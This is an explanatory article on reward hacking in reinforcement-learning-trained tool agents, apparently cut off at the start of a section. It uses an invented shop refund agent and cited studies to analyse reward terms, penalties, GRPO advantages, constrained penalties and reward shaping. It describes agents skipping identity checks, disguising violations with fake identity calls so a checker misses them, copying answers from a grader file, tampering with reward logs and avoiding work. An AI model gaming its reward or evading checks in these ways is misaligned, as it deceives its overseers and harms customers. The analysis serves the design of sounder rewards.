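# Reward hacking and reward design when agents are trained on task rewards and rule penalties

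## Agents, rewards and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained with reinforcement learning gains reward by exploiting a flaw in that reward, while doing no better, or worse, at the task its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a program or another model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is usually a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what the designers care about, so a system may learn to raise it without achieving their aim. In an early and much-cited case, a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles picking up power-ups instead of following the track.

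Agents create more opportunities for reward hacking. An agent is a language model that calls tools over several steps and reads the results, such as a support agent that can issue refunds or a coding agent that edits files and runs tests. Developers often train agents on a composite reward, a single training signal made from several parts. It usually includes a task reward for the final outcome, and often smaller terms for format or efficiency. It may also include penalties, which apply when a checker or a monitor reports that the agent broke the operator's rules. A checker is a deterministic program that tests an action, a log or a final state, and a monitor is a model that reads and judges the attempt. Each part of the reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and each can fail in a different way.

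### A refund agent and its rewards

In an invented example, a refund agent works for an online shop. When a customer asks for money back, the agent looks up the order, must verify the customer's identity, and then issues or refuses the refund according to the shop's rules. A rollout is one complete attempt, including all its tool calls, and messages to the customer count as tool calls here. When a rollout ends, four small programs each compute a number from it, and the trainer adds up the numbers. This loses information because different combinations of numbers can give the same total.

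| Reward term | How the program computes it | What the designer wants | What the term misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund correct | +1 if the final refund record matches the expected one, else 0 | The customer gets what the shop owes and no more | What the agent told the customer, and how it reached the result |
| Identity skipped | −1 if a refund goes out with no earlier identity call in the log | Money goes only to the account holder | Whether the identity call succeeded |
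| Format valid | +0.2 if the closing message has the required fields | A complete, readable message | Whether the fields are true |
| Few calls | +0.2 for six calls or fewer | No wasted time | Whether the calls left out were necessary ones |

A rollout that satisfies all four programs earns 1.4.

The gap in the first row also appears in real benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, using a rulebook and a set of tools. The tools enforce some of the rules and leave others to the agent. A rollout scores 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent could issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation,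 which the rules require. *MemComposer* (2026) documents a similar case in which an agent tells a customer to expect a refund of $60.78 for each laptop and $121.56 in total. Both amounts are wrong, but the database check passes because that task does not evaluate what the agent says about prices.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how common such cases are. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and had GPT-5 compare each transcript with the rules and the tool results. Between 27% and 78% of the rollouts that the benchmark scored as successes failed at least one of six checks, such as whether the agent stated the rules correctly or had done what it claimed. The exact figures call for some caution because GPT-5 judged its own transcripts along with the others, one failed check disqualifies a whole rollout, and a manual reading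 of 131 cases found faults in the benchmark itself, including contradictory reward signals. Cao and colleagues tested finished models and did no training, so these failures are not themselves reward hacking, but they suggest that a reward which depends only on the outcome leaves a lot of room for it.

A score of zero also gives little information about what the agent did wrong. *VICT* (2026) analyzes a τ-bench exchange task in which the agent scores zero whether it chooses an unavailable replacement, misreads the customer's fallback preference or leaves an item off the list.

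### What one training step does

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the model's way of choosing actions. Much of the literature on service agents uses the word in a different sense, calling a breach of the operator's rules a "policy violation". Training changes the model's policy a little at a time. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies the same formula to rollouts that include tool calls and are scored by a rule-based program.

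A step goes like this. The model attempts the same task several times, which gives a group of rollouts; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. A scorer assigns each rollout a reward. The algorithm then computes how much better or worse each rollout did than its own group, a quantity called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and std is the standard deviation. Finally, the optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make everything the model wrote in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and everything it wrote in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one. *DeepSeekMath* also limits how much a single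 update can change the probabilities and adds a term that discourages drift from a reference model.

Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts at one request, with the task reward as the only reward.

| Rollout | What happened | Task reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verifies identity, issues the correct refund | 1 | +1 |
| B | Issues the correct refund without verifying | 1 | +1 |
| C | Refuses a refund that the shop owes | 0 | −1 |
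| D | Refunds the wrong item | 0 | −1 |

The mean is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is therefore 0.5 as well, so the advantages come out at plus and minus 1. (Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation gives plus and minus 0.87. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention, and its version of the formula includes a small constant in the denominator for groups with no spread. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the task reward gives the update no direction at all.)

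The step treats rollouts A and B identically. It makes skipping the identity check more likely, to the same degree as carrying it out, only because the skip happened in a successful attempt. A bonus for fewer calls could make the step favour skipping if the bonus threshold fell between the two rollouts' call counts.

Because advantages are relative, rare outcomes get large ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation shrinks and the advantages grow. If one rollout in 64 scores 1 and the rest score 0, that rollout gets an advantage of about 7.9 and each of the others about −0.13. This is useful when the success is real, but if the task is so hard that honest attempts fail and the one success came through a flaw in the checker, the exploit gets the same large advantage.

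### Defining reward hacking

The definition at the start has three conditions: the agent gains proxy reward, the gain comes through a flaw in that reward, and the agent does no better at the intended task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses much the same idea for agents with tools, and keeps "specification gaming" as the broader term for meeting an objective as literally written without achieving its purpose. *Countdown-Code* (2026) stresses that the model is optimising exactly what it was trained to optimise, and that the fault lies in the proxy. The word "hacking" is therefore a bit misleading, because an agent can do it without anything resembling an intention to cheat.

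The flaw may be in the reward or in the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes rewards that are wrong as stated from environments with bugs or missing constraints that let the agent bypass the challenge, but calls the boundary fuzzy. The distinction matters mostly for deciding what to fix. The designer should change the reward if the refund agent's identity term ignores the result of the identity call, and fix the refund tool if it accepts orders that the agent has made up.

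Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of reward functions, not to an agent. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under reward function $R_1$ (with later rewards possibly discounted), and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same under $R_2$. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

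$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The refund agent is a simple example, again with invented numbers. A careful policy verifies every customer and settles 90 of 100 requests correctly, because a few customers give up halfway. A hasty policy never verifies anyone and settles 95 correctly. The task reward ranks the hasty policy higher, 0.95 to 0.90, but a designer who counts every unverified refund as a failure ranks it far lower. One such reversal is enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable.

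A proxy reward can leave out something the owner values and still be unhackable, meaning that no option scores higher on the proxy while being worse for the owner. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If it is rewarded for the attic alone, the proxy is hackable, because a clean attic then scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner would prefer.

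Their main theorem is that if the set of policies contains an open set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. A set of policies is open if any slight enough change to the action probabilities of a policy in it gives another policy in the set. A policy's expected reward is a sum over situations and actions, with each reward weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that situation. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of those frequencies, and when two directions differ, some small change in the frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy does not help, because that set also contains an open set.

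For the refund agent, this means that tuning the four weights will not make the reward safe in the strict sense as long as the total still ranks some policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem as a special case of a more general result, so the theorem seems well supported.

The theorem establishes only that there is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. It does not show whether training will reach either policy, or how much true reward the agent would lose by switching from the better one to the worse one. Under the definition, a difference of one refund in a million counts as much as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a poor proxy score and excellent real results can make a proxy hackable too,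 though training on the proxy is unlikely to find that policy.

The proof also covers only finite environments in which the reward depends on the current state and action. A language model with a fixed number of weights probably cannot realise every slight change of probabilities over every possible transcript. If so, its reachable policies contain no open set and the theorem does not strictly apply. Unhackable pairs may still be impossible for such a model, since Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets without an open subset that admit them and examples that do not. For finite sets of policies, they prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy, with a ranking different from the true one, always exists, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that the frequencies describing the policies must not all lie on one line. But this proof starts from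 the true reward, which the designer could not write down, so it does not give the designer a way to find such a proxy. Skalse and colleagues advise limiting the set of possible policies or controlling how hard training optimises.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a standard that almost every proxy fails cannot distinguish sensible proxies from silly ones. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving or the model before reinforcement learning. They call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps so that the highway flowed freely.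 True reward, the negative of total commuting time, fell from about −2,280 to about −57,380. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition for its proofs and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition also misses some cases that the designer would want to know about. Suppose the refund agent handled 40 requests in 100 properly before training, and afterwards handles 70 properly but fakes the identity check in another 20. If the designer's true score has gone up overall, the definition doesn't count the 20 faked checks as reward hacking.

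Counting exploits therefore requires examining individual rollouts and judging whether the answer is correct separately from how the agent got it. In one rollout of Thaman's benchmark, OpenAI's o3 had to extract matching record numbers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found an internal grader file that already contained the numbers and copied them in two calls. Thaman scores the rollout as both correct and an exploit, because the answer was right but o3 did not work it out from the log as intended.

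### Failures that resemble reward hacking

An honest failure is not reward hacking, because the agent gains no reward from it. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer who wants two orders refunded, each to the other order's payment method, but will accept the original methods if the shop does not allow that. The agent promises to try the swap before the rules are clear. This is poor service, but a flawed reward did not cause it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes a set of instructions that applies the same distinction to coding agents. When the tests contradict the specification, the agent should implement the specification, report the conflict and accept an honest failure.

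Ambiguous or badly written instructions make the third condition hard to apply, because it requires an intended task that the agent falls short of. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates a 2025 finding of specification gaming in reasoning models, by Bondarenko and colleagues, as only "weakly plausible", citing questionable prompting, an imprecise definition of the behaviour and little variation in the prompts. A clear instruction can also ask for the wrong behaviour. In a refund task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the operator tells the agent never to admit that the shop has denied a refund, and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. The benchmark marks this reply as wrong. The reply is false, but an agent that gives it is following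 its operator, which is a different fault from exploiting a reward.

Tampering with the reward channel means corrupting the process that produces the reward. The refund agent would be tampering if it wrote a fake identity call into the log that the checker reads. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and so does Thaman, who makes it one of six categories of exploit. It deserves its own name mainly because it has a different remedy, which in this example is to write-protect the log. The evidence for tampering is thinner than for ordinary exploits. The review of evidence on loss of control discusses a 2024 experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable environments rewrote their own reward functions. They did so in under 1% of cases in held-out environments, and after a training curriculum that may not arise naturally.

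The remaining cases are rule violations that no reward term covers, such as the unconfirmed returns in τ-bench. These count as reward hacking if breaking the rule raised the reward. If obeying would have scored the same, the agent broke a rule but did not hack the reward, although training may still entrench the habit, as it did with rollout B above.

Four invented cases, scored with the refund agent's four terms, put these distinctions to work.

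The agent asks a customer for details and calls the identity tool, which returns "no match". It issues the refund anyway. The log contains an identity call, so there is no penalty, and the rollout earns 1.4. Asking again and repeating the check would have pushed the rollout past six calls and reduced its reward by 0.2. This is reward hacking because the agent earns the reward for a verified refund without verifying anyone. Detecting it requires not just the total reward but a ground-truth score, a separate and more trustworthy measure of what happened that is kept out of training.

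In another rollout, the agent verifies the customer properly but misreads the delivery date and refuses a refund that the shop owes. It earns 0.4 for its format and for making few calls. This is an honest failure, and training will discourage it because the right decision would have earned 1.4.

Suppose the shop's rules require the agent to ask "shall I go ahead?" before any refund, but the agent verifies the customer and issues the refund without asking. The rollout takes six calls with the question and five without it, and earns 1.4 either way, so skipping the question is a rule violation but not reward hacking. If the limit for the bonus is lowered to five calls, skipping the question earns 0.2 more than asking it. If the agent then learns to skip the question, that is reward hacking. The behaviour is the same in both cases and only the reward differs, so it is often impossible to identify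 reward hacking from a transcript without also seeing the reward function.

In the doubtful case, a vague rule waives the identity check for "customers we already know", and the checker accepts the agent's own note that a customer is known. A customer cannot remember the details that the check requires. The agent sees three earlier orders on the account, notes that the customer is known, and pays the refund, earning a reward of 1.4. Insisting on verification would have earned it 0.4. The operator meant people who had logged in, but never wrote that down. The agent gained reward because of a flaw, but a new human employee might have read the rule the same way.

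One rollout is not enough to decide. It would help to test whether the agent still writes the note after the operator spells out the exemption, and whether it writes the note mostly for customers who would fail the check. The instructions for coding agents mentioned above include the rule "When uncertain, assume it's gaming." That rule is sensible for an agent deciding what to do, but researchers who used it to count exploits would count too many. It is better to report a doubtful case like this one as doubtful.

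## How a penalty for breaking rules can be gamed

A penalty lowers the reward of rollouts in which a checker reports a violation, but an agent can still earn more reward overall by breaking the rule. Whether the agent learns to obey depends on how much success it gives up by obeying, and on how often the checker misses violations or raises false alarms.

### The penalty as a price

A second invented version of the refund agent has only two reward terms. A rollout earns 1 if the final refund record is correct, and loses $\lambda$ if the checker reports that the agent paid out without verifying the customer. An honest rollout, in which the agent verifies the customer, succeeds with probability $p_h = 0.60$, since some customers cannot find their details and others give up. Skipping verification raises this probability to $p_s = 0.85$. The agent can also do nothing, which earns 0.

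The checker makes mistakes in both directions. It fires on a share $q = 0.4$ of the shortcuts and misses the rest, perhaps because even a failed identity call in the log satisfies it. It also fires on a share $f = 0.2$ of honest rollouts, perhaps because some identity calls never reach the log. The average rewards are then

$$\text{honest: } p_h - f\lambda = 0.60 - 0.2\lambda, \qquad \text{shortcut: } p_s - q\lambda = 0.85 - 0.4\lambda, \qquad \text{nothing: } 0.$$

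Honest work beats the shortcut when $(q-f)\lambda$ exceeds $p_s - p_h$, and it beats doing nothing when $f\lambda$ is less than $p_h$. As long as $q$ is larger than $f$, honesty is therefore the best option only if

$$\frac{p_s - p_h}{q - f} < \lambda < \frac{p_h}{f}.$$

With these numbers, the penalty must be between 1.25 and 3. If the checker catches only a quarter of the shortcuts ($q = 0.25$), the lower bound rises to $0.25/0.05 = 5$ while the upper bound stays at 3, so no penalty makes honesty the best option.

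| Penalty | Honest | Shortcut, q = 0.4 | Shortcut, q = 0.25 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0 |

Rearranging the two bounds gives a test of whether any penalty can work, which is that $q/p_s$ must be larger than $f/p_h$. This means shortcuts have to trigger more penalties per success than honest work does. With $q = 0.4$ the ratios are 0.47 and 0.33, so some penalties work. With $q = 0.25$ they are 0.29 and 0.33, so none do. Neither ratio depends on $\lambda$, so raising the penalty doesn't help when the checker is too weak. If the designer instead reduces false alarms so that $f$ falls to 0.1 while $q$ stays at 0.25, any penalty between about 1.7 and 6 works.

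The calculation is a simplified illustration. It assumes that all requests are alike, the four probabilities stay fixed during training, a rollout incurs at most one penalty, and the agent ends up choosing the option with the highest average reward after penalties. Real training starts from the model's existing behavior, so it cannot reinforce a shortcut that the model never tries.

If some requests are harder than others, a penalty that discourages the shortcut on ordinary requests can fail to do so on the harder ones. Suppose honest work succeeds only 30% of the time on the harder requests and everything else stays the same. At a penalty of 2, honest work on these requests earns −0.10, the shortcut earns 0.05 and doing nothing earns 0. GRPO compares rollouts on the same request, so training would push the agent towards honesty on ordinary requests and towards the shortcut on hard ones.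 A test on ordinary requests would not reveal the agent's use of the shortcut on hard ones.

The calculation implies four ways to game the penalty. The agent can break the rule and accept the penalty, or avoid the penalty by doing nothing. It can break the rule in ways that the checker rarely notices, which lowers $q$. If the designer adds credit for steps that look compliant, the agent can take those steps only to earn the credit.

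### Paying the price or doing nothing

At a penalty of 1, the shortcut earns slightly more reward than doing the task within the rules, so training favours an agent that breaks the rule even though the checker detects it. This is the easiest kind of gaming to notice, because the checker's count of violations stays high. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot-control models, similarly objects to fixed penalties because they make the balance between task and safety sensitive to a hand-chosen weight.

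A fixed penalty can still help a lot when the checker is sound. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever, a small program that picks examples for a prompt, so that a frozen language model would answer with an updated fact. An earlier system rewarded only successful updates, and its retriever learned to discard the examples that protect neighbouring facts. Wang and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the language model got a neighbouring fact wrong, and another when it failed a paraphrased question. The share of neighbouring facts preserved rose from 41.0% to 63.4%, and successful updates rose from 87.1% to 91.1%.

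They also let the program choose among more kinds of examples, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement. Conditions were also favourable, because the trainer could run the neighbouring question through the frozen model and check the answer. Even so, more than a third of the neighbouring facts were lost.

When the penalty is too high, the agent can do better by declining to act. This is the inaction trap, which a later section examines in a training experiment. Small reward terms can cause it well before the penalty looks extreme. The refund agent in the earlier example had two bonuses, 0.2 for a valid closing message and 0.2 for using six calls or fewer. With these added back, an agent that politely refuses everyone collects both, and so does one that takes the shortcut. An agent that does the work honestly collects only the first if that work always needs a seventh call.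 The penalty must then be above 2.25 to deter the shortcut and below 2 to keep the agent working, so the modest bonus for brevity leaves no penalty that does both.

*S1-VL* (2026) documents a real case of an efficiency term that taught a model to stop using its tool. ScienceOne AI trained the model to answer questions about scientific images, and gave it a sandbox in which it could run Python code to crop or enlarge an image. The original reward was

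$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}},$$

with terms for a correct answer, for consistent reasoning and for economical use of the tool. The tool term was there to discourage redundant calls. It gave full marks for zero or one call and fewer marks for each call after that.

The model converged on never calling the tool. Making no calls already earned a perfect tool score, and the consistency term also favored it. When the model cropped an image, a judge model also checked whether the crop showed what the question required. Rollouts without a crop skipped that check, so answering from the whole image was a safer way to earn a full score.

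ScienceOne AI repaired the reward by giving zero calls a tool score of 0 and adding a separate bonus for making at least one call, with each term weighted at 0.1. A correct and fully consistent answer now earns 0.8 with no calls, 1.0 with one call, and 0.9 with the maximum of eight. The model stopped avoiding the tool. The new reward probably rewarded some useful calls, because the training stage that used it raised accuracy on a benchmark of high-resolution images from 86.4% to 91.4%. However, the published ablations do not compare models trained on the old and new rewards, so the gain from the repair is unknown.

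The repair also creates the opposite bias. One pointless crop now adds 0.2 to the reward, even though ScienceOne AI prepared its training data partly to teach the model when image operations are unnecessary. The text of *S1-VL* also describes a rule that sets the whole reward to zero if the answer is wrong, but the printed formula omits it. Without that rule, a consistent wrong answer with one tool call would earn 0.5.

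*ASTRA* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, with no rule penalties but with the same problem of deciding how much the reward should discourage tool calls. It trained agents on jobs with several sub-tasks and changed only the reward between runs. Let $n$ be the number of sub-tasks, $\hat n$ the number solved and $c$ the number of tool calls. One run rewarded recall, $\hat n/n$, which does not penalize tool calls. The number of turns exploded, the rollouts kept getting longer, and training collapsed. Another run rewarded precision, $\hat n/c$. The agent became overly cautious and took far fewer turns, and training collapsed again, though later.

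Rewarding precision alone discourages work. On a job with four sub-tasks, an agent that solves the easiest one in a single call and then stops has a precision of 1, the same as an agent that solves all four in four calls. By the definition used here, stopping early for a full score is reward hacking. The extra calls in the recall run are closer to waste, since the agent still had to solve sub-tasks to earn any reward.

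*ASTRA* adopted the harmonic mean of the two as its reward, which kept the number of turns steady and training stable. Leaving out a tiny constant, it simplifies to $2\hat n/(n+c)$. Stopping after one sub-task out of four now earns 0.4, solving all four in four calls earns 1, and solving all four in eight calls earns 0.67. Another call is worth making whenever its chance of solving a further sub-task is more than half the current score. This threshold is low when the agent has achieved little, and it never exceeds 50%. The formula is therefore a much better way to reward efficiency than a fixed penalty per call, although the trainer must be able to verify each sub-task.

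### Breaking rules where the checker does not look

In practice, $q$ is an average over different ways of breaking the rule. Training can change how often the agent uses each one, so $q$ can change even when the checker does not, though we have treated it as fixed so far.

In the refund example, suppose half of the shortcuts openly skip the identity call, and the checker catches 70% of those. In the other half, the agent disguises the shortcut by making an identity call with invented details and ignoring the failure, and the checker catches 10%. The average catch rate is still 40%, so a penalty of 2 looks sensible from the table above. But at that penalty the open shortcut earns −0.55, honest work earns 0.20 and the disguised shortcut earns 0.65, so training would eliminate the open shortcut and spread the disguised one.

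The reported violation rate would then fall from 40% to 10%, even though every rollout still broke the rule. That is lower than the 20% an honest agent would show from false alarms alone. Raising the penalty makes the problem worse, because each increase reduces the honest agent's average reward by twice as much as the disguised agent's.

Testing the result of the identity call would close this gap, but the agent may find another in the same way. Replacing the checker with a monitor only changes which violations go undetected, because monitors also make errors.

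### Letting training set the penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning removes the need to guess $\lambda$. The designer instead chooses a limit $d$ on the rate of violations, and the algorithm raises or lowers the penalty until the measured rate meets the limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine this idea with GRPO. For one rule, they start from the problem

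$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_C$ is its violation rate. Training alternates between two steps. It first updates the model on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and then updates $\lambda$. In its basic form the second step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,\big(\hat J_C - d\big)\Big), \qquad \hat J_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i,$$

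where $\alpha$ is a step size, $N$ is the number of rollouts in the batch, and $C_i$ is 1 if the checker reports a violation in rollout $i$ and 0 otherwise. When too many rollouts have reported violations, the penalty goes up. When there are fewer than the limit allows, it comes down. (Girgis and colleagues also rescale the weights so that those for the reward and the rules add up to 1, which the basic rule omits.)

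They tested the method on a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning, and reported better adherence to the limits with equal or better task performance. In the grid world, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, and the limit for each violation was 1%. The simulator tracks exactly where the agent steps, whereas a shop's checker has only the log to work from. Since $\hat J_C$ is an average of the checker's reports, it depends on what the log contains.

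In the earlier refund example with a single kind of shortcut, $q = 0.4$ and $f = 0.2$, the limit is now set at 25%. The penalty $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the agent always takes the shortcut of skipping verification, so the reported rate is 40%. With a step size of 1, the penalty grows by 0.15 per update and passes 1.25 at the ninth. An idealised agent that always switches to the best option then stops taking the shortcut. The reported rate drops to 20%, and the penalty shrinks by 0.05 per update until the shortcut is the best option again. The penalty eventually fluctuates around 1.25, and the agent takes the shortcut about a quarter of the time.

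In general, if the agent attempts every request and breaks the rule in a share $v$ of them, the reported rate is $qv + f(1-v)$. Keeping that at or below $d$ means that

$$v \le \frac{d - f}{q - f} \qquad \text{when } q > f.$$

With no false alarms, the bound is $d/q$. A limit of 1% then allows a true violation rate of 2.5% if the checker catches 40% of violations, and 50% if it catches 2%. A designer who knew $q$ and $f$ could choose the limit accordingly, but the disguised shortcut shows why either number could change. A limit of 20% would force complete honesty if the only shortcut were one that the checker catches 40% of the time. But an agent that always uses the disguised version has a reported rate of 10%, so the algorithm treats the limit as met and lowers the penalty towards zero, even though every rollout breaks the rule.

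Strict limits have the reverse problem when there are false alarms. With $f = 0.2$, honest work exceeds a 1% limit, so the penalty rises until doing nothing is as attractive as honest work. The best way to satisfy the limit is then to serve 5% of customers honestly and decline the rest.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which deals with harmful text from chat models, raises a separate objection. The usual guarantee for methods that adjust a multiplier holds only on average across the successive policies, and averaging the parameters of those policies does not give a large model that has the guarantee. In the example above, the policy swings between honesty and shortcuts, so a single snapshot can differ from the average.

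*Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead uses a large fixed penalty that applies only when the model exceeds its limit. In theory, the penalty weight must be at least the maximum reward divided by the tolerated violation, which would be 100 for a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 1%, but in practice the method uses a moderate weight. This method also limits violations only on average, so an agent could meet the limit overall and still fail every customer of one rare type. If a refund agent's honest work sets off false alarms, a very large penalty would also push the agent back to inaction.

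### Credit for going through the motions

Designers sometimes reward compliance as well as penalize violations. If the refund agent received 0.1 for every identity call, ten calls about the same customer would add as much reward as a correct refund. Giving the bonus only once per rollout removes the incentive to repeat the call, but the agent can still earn the bonus with one call that serves no purpose.

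Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, measured the effect of a one-off bonus for tool use. They used 1,200 questions about spatial relationships to train a vision model that can zoom in on parts of an image. The model earned the bonus only when its answer was correct and the rollout included at least one zoom. The share of rollouts that used the zoom tool rose from about 20% to 100%. Accuracy reached 59.9%, compared with 59.2% for a model trained without the bonus, whose tool use had fallen to about 2%.

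The extra zooms added little information. Midway through training, the model with the bonus made roughly three times as many crops per question as the one without it, but its crops overlapped just as much, so it was mostly looking at the same places again. On a second benchmark its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 76.7% for the model without the bonus and 77.6% for the model before this training. This is a mild case, because accuracy on the main task did rise slightly, but the bonus mostly taught the model to call the tool more often.

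These results also complicate the S1-VL case, since they show that a fall in tool use need not be a failure. Kim and colleagues got their best accuracy, 62.9%, by rewarding variety in the model's output, and by the end that model used the tool in only about 3% of rollouts. Banning the tool from the start reduced accuracy to 58.1%, so early practice with it seems to have helped even though the model later mostly stopped using it. The number of tool calls is therefore a poor proxy, whether it is high or low, and one has to check whether an agent's answers got worse to decide if it is hacking the reward by dropping its tool.

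### Credit that the agent has to give back

The repeated identity calls are an example of an old problem with reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards for progress. Designers do this because reinforcement learning is slow when reward arrives only at the end. In the 1990s, a simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

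Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the classic solution. They traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to rewards that lack a particular form, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which represents how promising the state is. When an action takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, the extra reward is

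$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight that later rewards carry relative to earlier ones. The agent earns credit for entering a better state and loses it again on leaving. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

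If the potential is zero in every final state, the remaining term is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the rollout began. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

For the refund agent, let the potential be 0.3 once the customer has passed the identity check and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The first successful check earns 0.3. A second check earns nothing because the agent stays in the same state. When the rollout ends, the potential returns to zero and the agent loses the 0.3. Dropping the verified status and obtaining it again would also earn nothing overall, since the agent would lose 0.3 and then regain it.

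The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that in tasks with an end, the potential must be zero in all final states. If the trainer forgot this for the refund agent, the agent could verify a customer, refuse the refund and keep the 0.3, so it would again be rewarded for pointless verification. The classic theorem also assumes that the potential depends only on the state and stays fixed throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that both the agent and the information behind the shaping now often change during training.

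*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes later attempts to extend the theorem. The guarantee still holds when the potential also varies with time. A 2015 method was meant to convert any reward into a potential-based one by letting the potential depend on actions too, but a 2022 paper showed that this conversion can change which policy is best. As a remedy, the 2022 paper proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

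The theorem has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If an extra reward does not have the potential-based form, then for some environment and task reward, no policy that is best with the extra reward is best without it. An extra reward of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would need to know something about that environment to be sure.

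In GRPO, all rollouts in a group start from the same request, so without discounting, the shaping rewards in each rollout add up to the same constant. If the trainer sums all rewards into one number per rollout, subtracting the group mean removes this constant, and the advantages are the same as they would be without shaping. Shaping can therefore speed up learning only if the algorithm uses the rewards of individual steps.

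Potential-based shaping also cannot replace a penalty, because it preserves the ranking of policies even when the shortcut ranks first. In the refund example without a penalty, skipping verification earns 0.85 and honest work earns 0.60, and shaping leaves this gap of 0.25 unchanged. To make the agent prefer verification, the designer has to change the ranking by adding a reward or penalty that does not cancel out later.

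## Adding, normalising and gating several rewards

A penalty can make obeying the rules the behaviour with the highest reward, but the trainer must still combine the task reward and the penalty into one advantage per rollout. Most trainers add the two and apply GRPO to the total. Others normalise each reward separately before adding them, or use a gate, a condition that must hold before the agent receives another reward.

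### What the total hides

This example uses four invented rollouts of the refund agent on the same request. A correct refund gets a reward of 1, and a rule violation that the checker reports gets a penalty of 1.

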